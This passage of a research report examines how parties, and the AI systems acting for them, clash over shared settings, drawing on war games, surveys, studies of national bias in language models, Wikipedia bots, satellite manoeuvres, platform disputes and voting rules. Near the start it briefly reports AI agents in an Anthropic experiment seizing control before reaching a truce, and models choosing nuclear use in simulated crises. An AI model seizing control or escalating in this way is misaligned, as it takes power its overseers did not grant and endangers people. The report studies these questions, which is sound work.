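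No lives were at stake in these games, and a model may act differently when it believes its advice is real. Payne argues that the games are still useful for showing how models reason about an opponent, provided that researchers check the results against what is known about people. The models' habits were fairly consistent across scenarios, which supports his claim about reasoning. This consistency is weaker evidence for the rates of nuclear use, which probably depend much more on the set-up.

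The contrast with Anthropic's language experiment also suggests that the set-up matters. In that experiment, the newest model nearly always reached a truce, often after first seizing control. Newer training may explain part of the difference, but Anthropic's agents could also undo a lockout and ask a human to decide. Payne's models played heads of state and had nobody above them to ask.

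## Surveys and model tests of how far countries disagree

In the laboratory games and most of the simulations, researchers decided what each player wanted. Real parties have their own preferences, and the formal models predict trouble only where those preferences differ. Researchers have measured what people in different countries want AI systems to do and which political positions appear in the output of AI models from different countries. Both measurements bear on how far preferences differ.

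### The Moral Machine

The largest attempt to compare countries is the Moral Machine project on self-driving cars, which began in 2016. Visitors to its website chose which of two groups a car should spare in a crash. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions by 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. The dilemmas varied nine factors, including the number, age, sex and social status of the people at risk, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

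For each factor, Awad and colleagues calculated how much it changed the chance that visitors would spare someone. The difference between young and old was 0.49, so visitors saved the younger group about 75 percent of the time. The other two strong preferences worldwide were for saving humans over pets and more lives over fewer.

Awad and colleagues grouped the 130 countries that had at least 100 respondents by how similar their preferences were. They found a "Western" cluster with North America and much of Europe, an "Eastern" one that includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and a "Southern" one with Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. The preferences for saving the young and people of high status were both much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. Respondents in the Southern cluster also had a weaker preference for saving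 humans over pets and stronger preferences for saving women and fit people. All three clusters had about the same weak preference for saving pedestrians over passengers, and the same moderate preference for saving people who were obeying the law.

These are mostly differences of degree. Awad and colleagues describe the Eastern preference for the young as weaker, not reversed. They also compared clusters using standardised scores, which measure a difference against the usual spread between countries, so a small difference looks large if most countries are close together.

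Forced dilemmas can also exaggerate disagreement. Visitors could not answer that the car should ignore age, or that they hardly minded either way. Suppose everyone in one country leans very slightly towards saving a child, everyone in another leans very slightly towards saving an old person, and all of them would accept a rule that ignored age. Asked to choose between one child and one old person, the two countries would give opposite answers every time, and the data would show complete disagreement even though they could easily have settled on a rule.

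The visitors were also volunteers, and the national samples ranged from 101 people to 448,125. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that these samples may not represent each country, but they note that countries culturally further from the United States also gave answers further from the American ones, with a correlation of 0.49. This makes it unlikely that the differences are only noise. But people who use a website about driverless cars may differ less between countries than the general population does, in which case the study would understate how far countries disagree.

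### What people want AI systems to do

Many recent surveys ask how people feel about AI rather than what they want it to do. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) covers 32 countries and reports that excitement and nervousness are now almost equally common, often in the same people. Asians and Latin Americans were more excited, and Europeans and North Americans more nervous. But two equally nervous countries could want opposite rules if people in one feared that chatbots would spread dissent and people in the other feared that chatbots would suppress it.

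The Collective Intelligence Project runs a series of surveys called Global Dialogues. According to its *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, about 80 percent of respondents want AI agents to ask permission before acting in high-stakes matters such as handling money, even if this makes the agents slower. The *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, which draws on seven survey rounds with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries, reports that 73.1 percent support actively discouraging children from becoming attached to AI. Respondents were more evenly divided on other questions, with about 54 percent finding AI companions acceptable for lonely people and nearly half saying AI should face stricter rules than ordinary apps.

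These figures pool all countries, so they don't show how far one country is from another. For the round on agents, the Collective Intelligence Project surveyed 1,000 people from around 70 countries, or about 14 per country. An overall majority of 80 percent could mean that every country agrees or that a few countries strongly object. Whether an agent asks permission doesn't have to be a shared outcome either, because each user's agent can have its own setting. Disagreement about it would matter mainly if one rule had to apply to everyone.

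There is more evidence of division over who should make the rules. In Asia, about one in three respondents to Global Dialogues trusted AI companies, and confidence in government was lower. Europeans leaned towards public institutions. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* cites a Pew survey of 25 countries in which a median of 53 percent trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37 percent for the United States and 27 percent for China. Countries could therefore agree on a setting and still disagree about which of these powers should enforce it.

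Lau and Nugroho write in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that no standardised global data on attitudes to AI exist yet, and that Gallup is collecting some in more than 140 countries in 2026. The questions cover awareness, use and attitudes, so the answers may again show more about how people feel about AI than about which settings they want.

### Models from different countries

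If governments rely on models built at home, differences between the models could add to the differences between the governments. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, tested 19 models from the United States, China, Russia, Europe and the Middle East for such differences. They asked each model to describe 3,991 political figures, using whichever of the six official UN languages it supported. In a new conversation, the same model rated how favourable its description was, from "very negative" to "very positive". They separated the two steps so that the first prompt would look like an ordinary question.

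Both a model's country of origin and the language of the prompt affected which political figures it favoured. American models prompted in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while Chinese models prompted in Chinese were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Models from the same country also differed. Google's was more favourable to progressive figures than xAI's, and Baidu's leaned more towards China and Russia than Alibaba's.

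*IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) found much more agreement. It combined 212 political issues with thousands of realistic requests for help with writing, and tested eight models in English. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different), the two least similar models averaged only 0.02. Two models would also score 0.02 if one wrote favourably 58 percent of the time and the other 42 percent, and both wrote unfavourably otherwise, so the difference is less negligible than the score suggests. Still, the models clearly differed on very few issues. The two largest differences concerned China's political system and its internet restrictions, on which Alibaba's Qwen, the only Chinese model family in the test, was more positive or neutral than the rest.

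The two results are compatible. Buyl and colleagues searched for the figures and themes that divided the models most, and subtracted what the models had in common before comparing regions. Röttger and colleagues averaged over issues ranging from gender-inclusive language to carbon emissions. The studies suggest that models from different countries mostly agree but diverge on the politics of their home countries, which may be what governments care about most.

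Agreement between models does not mean that publics agree. On 17 of 20 issues, the models in *IssueBench* were closer to Democratic than to Republican voters in the United States. The models could share a position that much of the public in any country rejects.

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, tried to find out where models' national leanings come from. They tested seven small models before and after post-training, the stage in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant. Each prompt described an incident between two countries, such as the shooting down of a military aircraft, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. A second version asked which had acted less justifiably, and they kept only the scenarios in which the preferred answer usually switched to the other country. The table shows the average odds that a Chinese model prompted in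 English would side with China, converted to percentages.

| Model (developer) | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | 46% | 95% |
| Baichuan 2 (Baichuan) | 44% | 54% |
| GLM 4 (Zhipu) | 19% | 48% |
| Yi 1.5 (01.AI) | 38% | 33% |

All three Western models moved away from China, so six of the seven models moved toward their maker's side. With so few models, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance one time in eight. Only Qwen ended up clearly on China's side, but its final choices were split almost evenly when it could write a sentence or two of explanation before answering. Bladon and Bent can't tell whether a developer intended a shift or caused it by accident while training for something else.

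The effect of language is even less consistent:

- *Taiwan's sovereignty.* In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), 15 of 17 models answered differently in Chinese and English. DeepSeek Chat passed five of ten questions in Chinese and only one in English.
- *Questions based on Chinese-language news.* *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports the opposite pattern for another DeepSeek model. Bias was highest in Simplified Chinese and almost absent in English across 1,200 questions.
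- *Disputes between countries.* *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) found only marginal differences between English, Russian, French and Chinese prompts.
- *Conflicting information in different languages.* In *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), eastern and western models had broadly similar biases, with some evidence that each group favoured its home language.

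These studies don't refute one another, because they used different models and questions, but we can't assume that a finding about one model and language holds for another. Many of the models are also old. Buyl et al. and Röttger et al., for example, tested models from 2024.

An AI system acting for a government would have both instructions and default leanings, and instructions usually override leanings. When Röttger and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to write in favour of something, it consistently did so on 79 percent of issues, and when they asked it to write against something, it did so on 93 percent. But a strong leaning is harder to remove. When Bladon and Bent told Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible, its odds of siding with China fell from about 22 to 1 to about 4 to 1. A government using a foreign model might therefore get advice that favours the maker's country in disputes between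 the two countries.

### Scoring disagreement by topic

Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, propose a way to put disagreement between any mix of people and AI systems into one number. For each topic, they estimate the probability c that two parties' goals are incompatible. Each party also gives the topic a weight w between 0 and 1 for how much it matters. The score for parties 1 and 2 is

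c × √(w₁ × w₂)

Each topic's score is the average over all pairs, and the overall score is the average over all topics. A pair scores 0 on a topic if either party is indifferent to it, however incompatible their goals are.

In their example, a shopper, a shop and its recommendation system score 0.09 on groceries, where all three gain from a quick and cheap order. They score 0.42 on household goods, where the system's recommendations lead the shopper to buy on impulse. The overall score is 0.26. Scoring each topic separately is useful because two parties can agree closely on one topic and conflict on another.

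However, the overall score may not show that a bargain is possible. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that two countries share a platform and want incompatible rules on two topics, so c is 1 for both topics.

| | Weights on advertising (A, B) | Weights on privacy (A, B) | Score on each topic | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different priorities | 1, 0.09 | 0.09, 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Same priorities | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

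The score is the same whether A and B have the same priorities or different ones, but they gain from dividing the choices between them only if their priorities differ. A can then choose the advertising rule and B the privacy rule, and each gets almost everything it cares about.

Averaging can also hide conflict over the topic that matters most. Kierans and colleagues apply the score to self-driving cars and pedestrians, with eight topics such as collisions, red lights and speed. If half the population are cars and the two groups' goals conflict completely, the paper's weights give a score of about 0.35 for hitting a pedestrian but an average of only about 0.11 across all topics. The cars' weights come from a driving benchmark's penalties, and the pedestrians' weights are estimates. Kierans and colleagues leave nation-states to future work, so nobody has yet used the score to measure how far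 governments disagree.

### Governments and the strength of their preferences

Conflict over a shared outcome depends on what governments want, which neither surveys of the public nor tests of models reliably show. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving proposed in 2017 that cars should not distinguish between people by age, although saving the young was one of the strongest preferences in the Moral Machine data. A researcher who inferred Germany's position from public opinion could have been wrong about age, the question that divided the country clusters most. Governments may also want things that surveys rarely cover, such as the power to switch a system off.

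None of these studies measures how strongly a government holds its preference, and few measure strength of preference at all. The Moral Machine shows how people rank one consideration against another when they must choose. The Global Dialogues question about permission includes a drawback, slower service, but it is a small one. The odds in Bladon and Bent's test show how firmly a model picks an answer, not what its maker's government would risk. Kierans and colleagues include weights, but they assumed the values.

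This omission matters as much as the uncertainty about the gap. In the clash model, doubling how much both parties mind missing their preferred settings wastes as much extra effort as doubling the distance between those settings. Governments could therefore do each other more harm over a small disagreement about something vital than over a large one about something minor.

What a government gives up to get an outcome is better evidence of how much the country cares about it than what citizens tell pollsters. Kazakhstan sent electricity to Kyrgyzstan partly to secure its own summer water supply, and the value of that electricity sets at least a rough lower limit on what the water was worth to Kazakhstan. For AI, the closest equivalent is probably what governments and companies have given up in disputes over platform rules.

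## Disputes over automated systems already in use

Automated systems have affected shared outcomes for years, and some have caused disputes. These disputes show what real parties did when they wanted different things, and sometimes what they were willing to give up. The systems range from simple scripts on Wikipedia to the algorithm that chooses videos on TikTok, but none is an AI agent bargaining for a government.

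### Wikipedia's editing bots

A Wikipedia article is a shared outcome because every reader gets the same text. Volunteers write bots, small programs that do routine work such as repairing links and removing vandalism. A revert undoes someone's edit by restoring the earlier text.

In *Even Good Bots Fight*, Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2016) counted reverts, which undo another editor's changes, in 13 language editions of Wikipedia over its first ten years. On English Wikipedia, each bot reverted other bots an average of 105 times, while each person reverted other people an average of 3 times. The average for bots was 24 on German Wikipedia and 185 on Portuguese Wikipedia. Among pairs of bots on English Wikipedia in which one had reverted the other, the reverts went both ways in 46 percent, compared with 9 percent for pairs of people.

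Journalists took this as evidence that the bots were out of control, but Tsvetkova and colleagues pointed out that bots make far more edits than people. In their data, about 0.2 percent of English bots' edits reverted other bots, while the equivalent figure for people was 7.9 percent. They traced most of the disagreement to bots that maintained links between language editions, and believed it had ended after 2013, when a central database took over those links.

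Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, repeated the count for seven languages up to 2016 and examined what the bots were doing. They found 924,945 reverts between bots, 561,936 of them in articles. Of the reverts in articles, 95.8 percent were routine maintenance, either work on links between languages or repair of redirects, which send a reader from an alternative title to the article itself.

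In 2009 an editor added spaces around the dash in the title of Wikipedia's article on relations between Japan and the United States, and a bot called Xqbot updated a redirect to match. Seven months later another editor removed the spaces, and DarknessBot changed the redirect back. This counts as one bot reverting another, but both bots ran the same code for the same purpose. Any disagreement was between the two editors, over the spacing in the title.

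Geiger and Halfaker estimate that about 0.5 percent of the reverts between bots in articles were real conflict, and at most 4 percent. Treating every revert as conflict overstates the problem by a factor of 25 to 200. They also found that in 93.9 percent of cases the reverted bot never reverted back on the same page. This is compatible with the earlier figure of 46 percent, which counted two bots as reverting each other even if they did so on different pages. Bots that each repair thousands of links will probably revert each other on different pages eventually, without ever conflicting over any one page.

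The replication also has weaknesses. It classified most reverts by the short summaries that owners program their bots to leave, and a faulty bot can leave a misleading summary. Both researchers had also worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, which supports Wikipedia. But they checked random samples by hand and published their data.

Some Wikipedia bots did fight each other. From April 2010 to October 2012, Mathbot kept writing links in a long form and FrescoBot shortened them. The two bots reverted each other 41 times before anyone noticed. In July 2016, a bug made Cyberbot II delete parts of references, which AnomieBOT then restored. They reverted each other 396 times, including 41 times on one page in four days. Automation prolonged the first fight and sped up the second. In both cases, the bots' owners did not disagree about what the articles should contain, and the fight ended soon after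 someone told the owner of the bot responsible.

Wikipedia volunteers disagreed over lists made by a bot called Mathbot. The lists linked to redirects, which helped the volunteers who maintained the mathematics articles but went against Wikipedia's guidelines, so other bots kept changing the links. After two months and 17,500 words of debate, the volunteers agreed that the public lists would follow the guidelines and that Mathbot would keep separate lists for the mathematicians.

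Counting reversals can also miss conflict, because in the clash model both parties push hard while the outcome barely moves.

### Satellites that steer themselves

When two satellites are about to pass close to each other, the distance between them is a shared outcome, and both operators want it to be large. The operators can still fail if both satellites move or neither does.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two satellites will collide if neither changes course. A collision costs each operator 1,000, and a manoeuvre costs 1 in fuel. If both move without consulting each other, they have a one-in-ten chance of colliding. The table gives the expected results, with the first operator's listed first.

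| | Second satellite moves | Second satellite holds course |
|---|---|---|
| First satellite moves | −101, −101 | −1, 0 |
| First satellite holds course | 0, −1 | −1,000, −1,000 |

There are two Nash equilibria in which neither operator chooses at random, and in each of them exactly one satellite moves. Each operator would prefer the other to spend the fuel, but this matters very little compared with the danger of a collision. Without a rule about who moves, both operators could choose at random. In that equilibrium, each satellite moves 91 percent of the time, exactly one moves only about one time in six, and each operator loses 92 on average. With any such rule, neither would lose more than 1.

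NASA's *Nonreimbursable Space Act Agreement* with SpaceX contains such a rule. They announced it in March 2021, according to SatNews' *NASA, SpaceX Sign Joint Spaceflight Safety Agreement* (2021). SpaceX's Starlink satellites, which provide internet access, assess risks and manoeuvre by themselves. NASA therefore agreed to hold course while they move, except when a fault or launch problem prevents a Starlink satellite from steering. SpaceX sends its satellites' predicted paths at least three times a day, and NASA tries to give at least eight hours' notice of any emergency change of course. Neither side pays the other, because moving a satellite usually costs little, whereas releasing water on the Syr Darya was expensive enough to need compensation in fuel.

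Operators in rival states have found this harder. In 2021 China complained to the United Nations that Starlink satellites had twice come close to its space station. According to an article in The Space Review, the station manoeuvred both times, and Starlink satellites were set by default to move when they came close to another operator's spacecraft. Such a default can't prevent both sides from moving if the other operator doesn't know about it or doesn't trust it.

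Coordination has improved somewhat since then. For years, when NASA expected a close approach between satellites, it would alert China's space agency, ask it not to maneuver and offer to move NASA's satellite instead. In October 2025 the Chinese agency made the same offer to NASA for the first time, according to *China reached out to NASA to avoid a potential satellite collision*.

That December, a Starlink satellite and one from a Chinese commercial launch passed within about 200 metres of each other. Thubron (2025), in *SpaceX says a near-collision with Chinese satellite shows how crowded orbit has become*, gives both companies' accounts. Michael Nicolls, a vice-president at SpaceX, said that as far as the company knew, nobody had coordinated the launch with existing operators. CAS Space, which launched the rocket, replied that it had chosen the launch time to avoid known objects and that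 the close approach came nearly 48 hours after the satellites separated from its rocket. Both accounts may be true, and they leave open who was responsible for warning SpaceX after the launch.

Chinese researchers cited in SlashGear's *Starlink Lowers Over 4,000 Satellites Following Near-Miss With China* (2026) wrote that the relevant orbital data became available less than 14 minutes before the satellites passed. They also linked the near-miss to SpaceX's decision to lower about 4,400 satellites from 550 to 480 kilometres during 2026. SpaceX described the move as a safety measure and did not need an agreement with China to carry it out. The researchers warned that mistakes in coordinating the move could lead to collisions.

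Automation mainly increases the number of manoeuvres that satellites make to avoid collisions. Pultarova (2026) reports in *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* that Starlink satellites made more than 355,000 of these manoeuvres in the year to May 2026. They move when the estimated chance of a collision exceeds three in ten million, a threshold more than 300 times lower than a common industry benchmark. Oktenli (2026) warns in *A collision probability is not permission to maneuver* that each manoeuvre can make another operator's forecasts wrong and prompt a second manoeuvre. Oktenli doesn't think a cascade of manoeuvres is inevitable, and proposes that operators tell each other who has accepted responsibility for moving and when that responsibility expires.

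Starlink's default of moving its satellites works well when the other operator holds course, but two fleets with that default would both move. This problem may become more important as other large fleets appear. SpaceSail, a Chinese company, plans to launch more than 10,000 satellites.

Operators could avoid many of these problems by publishing their satellites' predicted positions, as SpaceX does, and in October 2026 Nicolls called on all of them to do so. Sayers (2026), in *SpaceXAI's Plan To Deal With Starlink Collisions Is Facing An International Obstacle*, reports that Chinese and Russian organisations are especially reluctant, and that some in the United States, Europe and Japan also refuse. They have given no official reason, but Sayers suspects political tension. The operators agree that their satellites should not collide but disagree about secrecy.

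### Control of TikTok's algorithm

TikTok's recommendation algorithm chooses different videos for different users, but it uses the same rules for everyone. American politicians feared that the Chinese government could use TikTok's owner, ByteDance, to obtain data on Americans and to promote its own views.

In April 2024 Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok's US assets or face a ban. The Supreme Court upheld it, but President Trump repeatedly delayed its enforcement. In January 2026 ByteDance completed a deal that put the US business into a new company. The Business Times' *US lawmakers say TikTok joint venture deal needs scrutiny from Congress* reports that American and other investors hold 80.1 percent of the company and ByteDance 19.9 percent.

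The new company will retrain the algorithm using only American users' data and makes its own content moderation decisions, according to Mynavi News' *TikTok、米国事業の移管を完了* (2026). As with Mathbot's lists, the parties created a separate version so that they shared less of the outcome.

The law regulated who controlled the algorithm more than how it was set. A sale could have satisfied it even if the new owner kept recommending the same videos. ByteDance faced a version of the commitment problem, because it could promise never to slant the recommendations, but outsiders would have found it hard to check. Automation made checking harder, since each user sees a different selection of videos and a small change in the rules could affect millions of people without their noticing.

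China's position is less clear. Its embassy in Washington said only that it had been consistent. According to MeriTalk's *TikTok’s Ownership Changed, Lawmakers Want to Know What Didn’t*, Trump announced that President Xi had approved the deal, but gave no details of the approval.

The deal didn't end the dispute within the United States. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, asked whether it prevented Chinese influence over the algorithm. Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, complained that the White House had released almost no information. In July 2026, Rozen (2026) reported in *TikTok US chief security officer to testify before US House* that the new company's security chief would testify on 15 September. TikTok later withdrew from a planned session, and its representatives are now due at a round table on 15 December, according to Kommersant (2026), citing the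 news site The Information.

The European Union also has a dispute with TikTok over how the app's recommendation algorithm is set. On 6 November 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, issued preliminary findings that the algorithm draws users into harmful "rabbit holes" by showing them ever more of what they have already watched. AFP's *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026) lists changes the Commission suggested, such as no longer using viewing time to choose videos and relying more on what users say they want. TikTok could be fined up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover. Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA* reports that the company called the Commission's statements fundamentally inaccurate.

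The American and European complaints about TikTok appear to have different motives. If an American company with no Chinese ties owned all of TikTok, most of the American complaint would disappear. The European complaint would probably remain, since in July the European Commission told Meta, an American company, to change the design of Facebook and Instagram.

### Enforcement against X

In December 2025 the European Commission fined X, Elon Musk's social network, €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. This was the first fine under the act and followed a two-year investigation.

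*What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) describes three breaches. X gave paying subscribers the blue checkmark it had previously used to mark accounts whose identity it had verified, kept an inadequate archive of advertisements, and restricted researchers' access to public data. The decision also discusses ranking, because X displays subscribers' replies more prominently, especially those of subscribers on higher-priced plans. But none of the three breaches concerned which opinions X should promote or remove.

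American officials nevertheless treated the fine as an attack on free speech and trade. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called it an attack on American platforms and the American people. The ambassador to the EU, Andrew Puzder, objected to censorship and "burdensome regulations", and said the United States expected fair and reciprocal trade. X closed the Commission's advertising account, which had reportedly not been used since 2021 (Thubron, 2025, *Musk goes full Musk after X gets hit*). In January 2026 a committee of the US House of Representatives published the Commission's confidential decision. In *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X*, Alaphilippe (2026) describes the publication as part of a campaign against European sovereignty.

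The disagreement over X's design narrowed in July 2026, when the Commission accepted X's proposed measures to correct its breaches, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). But the dispute between the governments grew in September, when the US Justice Department applied to support X's ongoing case to have the EU's General Court annul the fine. Boston 25 News' *EU vows to defend its stand against X* reports that the department accused the Commission of trying to regulate American companies outside its jurisdiction. The Commission replied that the EU has a sovereign right to make laws that protect its citizens.

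The governments' dispute continued after July and seems to be mainly about authority, money and trade rather than checkmarks. The Justice Department warned that the fine could have significant implications for other American companies, which would be a reason to fight it even if X changed its design. The Commission said the case would not affect its tariff talks with Washington, but the American ambassador had already linked regulation to trade.

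The fines so far are weak evidence against the claim that the EU is singling out American companies. inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien* reports only three fines, and the two larger ones went to the Chinese retailers AliExpress (€550 million) and Temu (€200 million). Three fines are too few to rule out bias, and other cases against American companies are still open.

One of these disputes concerns Grok, the AI chatbot built into X. In late 2025 and early 2026, users used it to turn photographs of real people, including children, into sexualised images. Vergnolle wrote on 3 December 2026, in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, that the European Commission was still investigating, while the US administration was pressing European regulators to enforce the act less strictly. Vergnolle points out that child abuse material is the most clearly illegal kind of content.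 The American pressure is therefore better explained by opposition to European enforcement in general than by a different preference about such images.

X can partly choose whether all its users share the same rules. It could use a different design for European users, but people in different countries read the same conversations, so a change to checkmarks or ranking in Europe could also affect what Americans see. A company that runs one version worldwide can extend one government's rule to all its users.

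The governments gave up little in taking most of the known steps in this dispute, such as making public statements and filing a court application. These steps are therefore weaker evidence of how strongly each side feels than Kazakhstan's deliveries of electricity to Kyrgyzstan were.

### The European power grid in 2018

A dispute over continental Europe's power grid is a useful comparison, though it involved no AI. Every country connected to the grid shares one frequency, 50 hertz. If generators supply less power than people use, the frequency drops everywhere, so each operator is responsible for balancing supply and demand in its own area.

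From mid-January 2018, the grid's frequency was slightly too low for weeks. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, traced the problem to Serbia and Kosovo and put the missing energy at 113 gigawatt-hours by early March. Clocks that keep time by the grid's frequency lost almost six minutes in about seven weeks, which means the frequency was on average only about 0.004 hertz too low.

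Nobody wanted the grid to run at 49.996 hertz, so the disagreement gap for the frequency was zero, and the problem was closer to free-riding than to a clash. Kosovo was using more electricity than it supplied, and Serbia, whose operator was responsible for balancing the wider area, did not make up the difference. The two disagreed about who should pay for electricity used in northern Kosovo, where most people are Serbs and many did not pay Kosovo's power company. Serbia does not recognise Kosovo's independence, which made the dispute harder to settle.

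Power plants in other countries automatically produce more when the frequency drops. This prevented a blackout but also allowed the shortfall to continue for weeks at other people's expense. The two operators told ENTSO-E in March that they had ended the shortfall, and operators then ran the grid slightly fast until the clocks caught up in early April. In December 2020 Kosovo's operator began balancing its own area in partnership with Albania, which separated the parties' responsibilities while they continued to share the same frequency.

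### From single cases to a rate of conflict

The single case of Mathbot and FrescoBot shows that automated systems can undo each other's work for thirty months even though their owners agree. Measuring how often this happens requires a count of all the occasions on which it could have happened, and only Wikipedia comes close to providing one.

The rate of conflict between Wikipedia bots depends on what it is measured against. Geiger and Halfaker found that reverts between bots made up 0.5 to 1 percent of bots' edits to articles. If 0.5 to 4 percent of those reverts were real conflict, the rate is between one in 40,000 edits and one in 2,500. Most edits involve no disagreement, so the share of disagreements that turned into conflict would be a more useful measure, but nobody has counted the disagreements that owners settled before their bots interacted.

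Wikipedia also supervises its bots unusually closely. A committee must approve each bot's task before the bot may edit articles, and any administrator can block a bot that malfunctions. These rules probably prevented some conflicts and shortened others. A conflict rate measured under them would be weak evidence about governments, which have no administrator above them.

The other disputes became known because something went wrong or a party wanted publicity. SpaceX chose to announce the near miss of December 2025, but an operator that keeps its orbits secret can also keep its near misses secret. Governments likewise have no reason to announce every platform rule they settled by telephone. Adding more cases from news reports would not make the sample representative, since reporters rarely cover disputes that were avoided.

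It is also hard to tell how much automation contributed to a dispute. The United States and the EU argue about trade in many goods that involve no algorithm, and Serbia and Kosovo's dispute over electricity involved no AI. To measure what AI adds, researchers would need to compare similar disagreements with and without it.

None of these cases involved two governments using AI systems to push one outcome in opposite directions. The bots belonged to volunteers, the satellite operators wanted the same outcome, and governments used laws and lawsuits in their disputes over platforms. The closest real example of the clash model is two simple programs editing links on Wikipedia.

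## Institutions proposed for choosing a shared setting

Unlike the owners of Wikipedia's bots, states have no administrator above them, so an institution that chooses a setting for them must first get their consent. It also needs a rule for making decisions, a way to detect cheating and some reason for powerful states to take part. The most precise proposals come from work on solar geoengineering and apply to AI only by analogy. Proposals about AI mostly concern who would own a very powerful system, with less detail on how the owners would settle a disagreement.

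### Voting on the level

Weitzman's remedy for the free-driver problem is a vote in which an increase needs more support than a decrease. The threshold comes from a short calculation. Suppose each unit too much costs a voter o, and each unit too little costs u. At the current level, a share p of the voters want more. Raising the level by one small unit saves each of them u and costs each of the others o, so it lowers the total loss if

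p·u > (1 − p)·o

This is the same as p > o/(o + u). Weitzman tentatively suggests a ratio of o = 3 to u = 1, under which an increase needs 75 percent of the votes and a decrease needs 25 percent. Weitzman (2018), in *Thinking about SG*, gives a threshold of two-thirds if too much is twice as bad as too little, and four-fifths if it is four times as bad. If both are equally bad, the threshold is one half and the vote selects the median.

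The five equal countries in the free-driver example prefer levels of 0, 1, 1, 2 and 5. Four of them want at least 1, so a proposal to go from 0 to 1 passes with 80 percent. A proposal to go from 1 to 2 gets 40 percent and fails. Only one country wants to return to 0, and its 20 percent is too little for a decrease. The vote therefore settles on 1, the level with the lowest total loss. Weitzman proves that the vote always minimizes total loss if all voters have the same o and u. Voters also have no reason to lie, because the rule always selects the setting preferred by the voter at a fixed place in the ranking, here a quarter of the way up from the lowest.

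Weitzman admits that equal losses are a strong assumption. Suppose the country that prefers 5 has failing harvests and loses ten times as much per unit as the others. Going from 1 to 2 would increase the losses of the three countries that want less by 3 each, or 9 in total. It would reduce the losses of the other two countries by 1 and 10, or 11 in total. The best level is now 2, but the proposal still fails with 40 percent of the vote.

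Posner and Weyl (2015), in *Voting Squared*, make the same complaint about ordinary elections, which give no extra weight to people with more at stake. They propose quadratic voting, in which people pay the square of the number of votes they buy, so one vote costs 1 and ten votes cost 100. Each further vote costs more than the last, so people buy votes roughly in proportion to their stakes. If the five countries did this, the proposal to go from 1 to 2 would pass by 11 votes to 9, and a proposal to go on to 3 would fail by 10 to 12. But a poor country with failing harvests might not be able to afford ten votes. Quadratic voting also works best with many voters who are each unlikely to decide the result, rather than with a handful of states.

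Weitzman imagines a world assembly with votes in proportion to population, an executive that can penalise countries that disobey, and a court. India and China each have 17 to 18 percent of the world's people, so together they could block any increase and force any decrease. The United States would have about 4 percent of the votes, although it is one of the two countries thought able to geoengineer against strong opposition. It would therefore lose the most influence under the assembly, which it could easily defy. Weitzman says he has no good answer to why countries would join, except to ask what the alternatives are.

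Some states may care about more than which level is chosen. *Who Can Govern from a House on Fire?* points to a long history of powerful states seeking status by trying to master the environment. That history is a reason to doubt that a state seeking status this way would submit to a vote, even if it liked the result.

The countries would also have to agree on the ratio of o to u. A country that wants a high level has a reason to argue that too little is as dangerous as too much, since this would lower the threshold to 50 percent. Ideally, Weitzman would have countries settle the ratio at a constitutional convention, before they know which side they will be on. His rule deals with the free driver but leaves room for normative disagreement, and it depends on somebody being willing to impose penalties.

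An assembly could probably see whether a country was flying a fleet of sulphur-spraying aircraft, but to enforce a vote on an AI system's settings, it would need access to the system's records. The vote would also work only for settings with one dimension, because medians and similar rules can give poor results with several dimensions.

### Agreements that nobody has to enforce

States that reject a vote may still keep an agreement if breaking it would start a clash. Lehmann finds that the agreement two states are least tempted to break sets the same temperature that a clash would produce, but the states reach it without working against each other.

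In Lehmann's example, one side wants 2 degrees of cooling and the other wants 1 degree of warming. If they clash, the first cools the planet by five-thirds of a degree and the second warms it by four-thirds, so the temperature falls by a third of a degree. If they agreed, each could cool it by a sixth of a degree, which would give the same result with a ninth of the activity. By Lehmann's formulas, the loss would fall from 7.3 to 2.8 for the side that wants cooling and from 6.3 to 1.8 for the other.

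Such an agreement needs only the consent of the two sides, and they can use the likely result of a clash as a starting point for choosing the setting. The agreement would seem less fair if one side could push with less effort, because a clash would then end closer to that side's preferred setting, and an agreement that copied that result would favour the same side. The agreement also relies on each side noticing a breach.

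Another approach is to change what the free driver wants. *International Climate Agreements under The Threat of Solar Geoengineering* (McEvoy, McGinty and colleagues, 2023) models a treaty that limits only greenhouse-gas emissions. Countries decide whether to join, the members cut emissions together, and then every country may geoengineer as much as it likes. The deeper the cuts, the less geoengineering the free driver wants, which gives countries a reason to join. McEvoy and colleagues call this the "anti-driver" incentive. It competes with the usual temptation to stay out and let others pay for the cuts.

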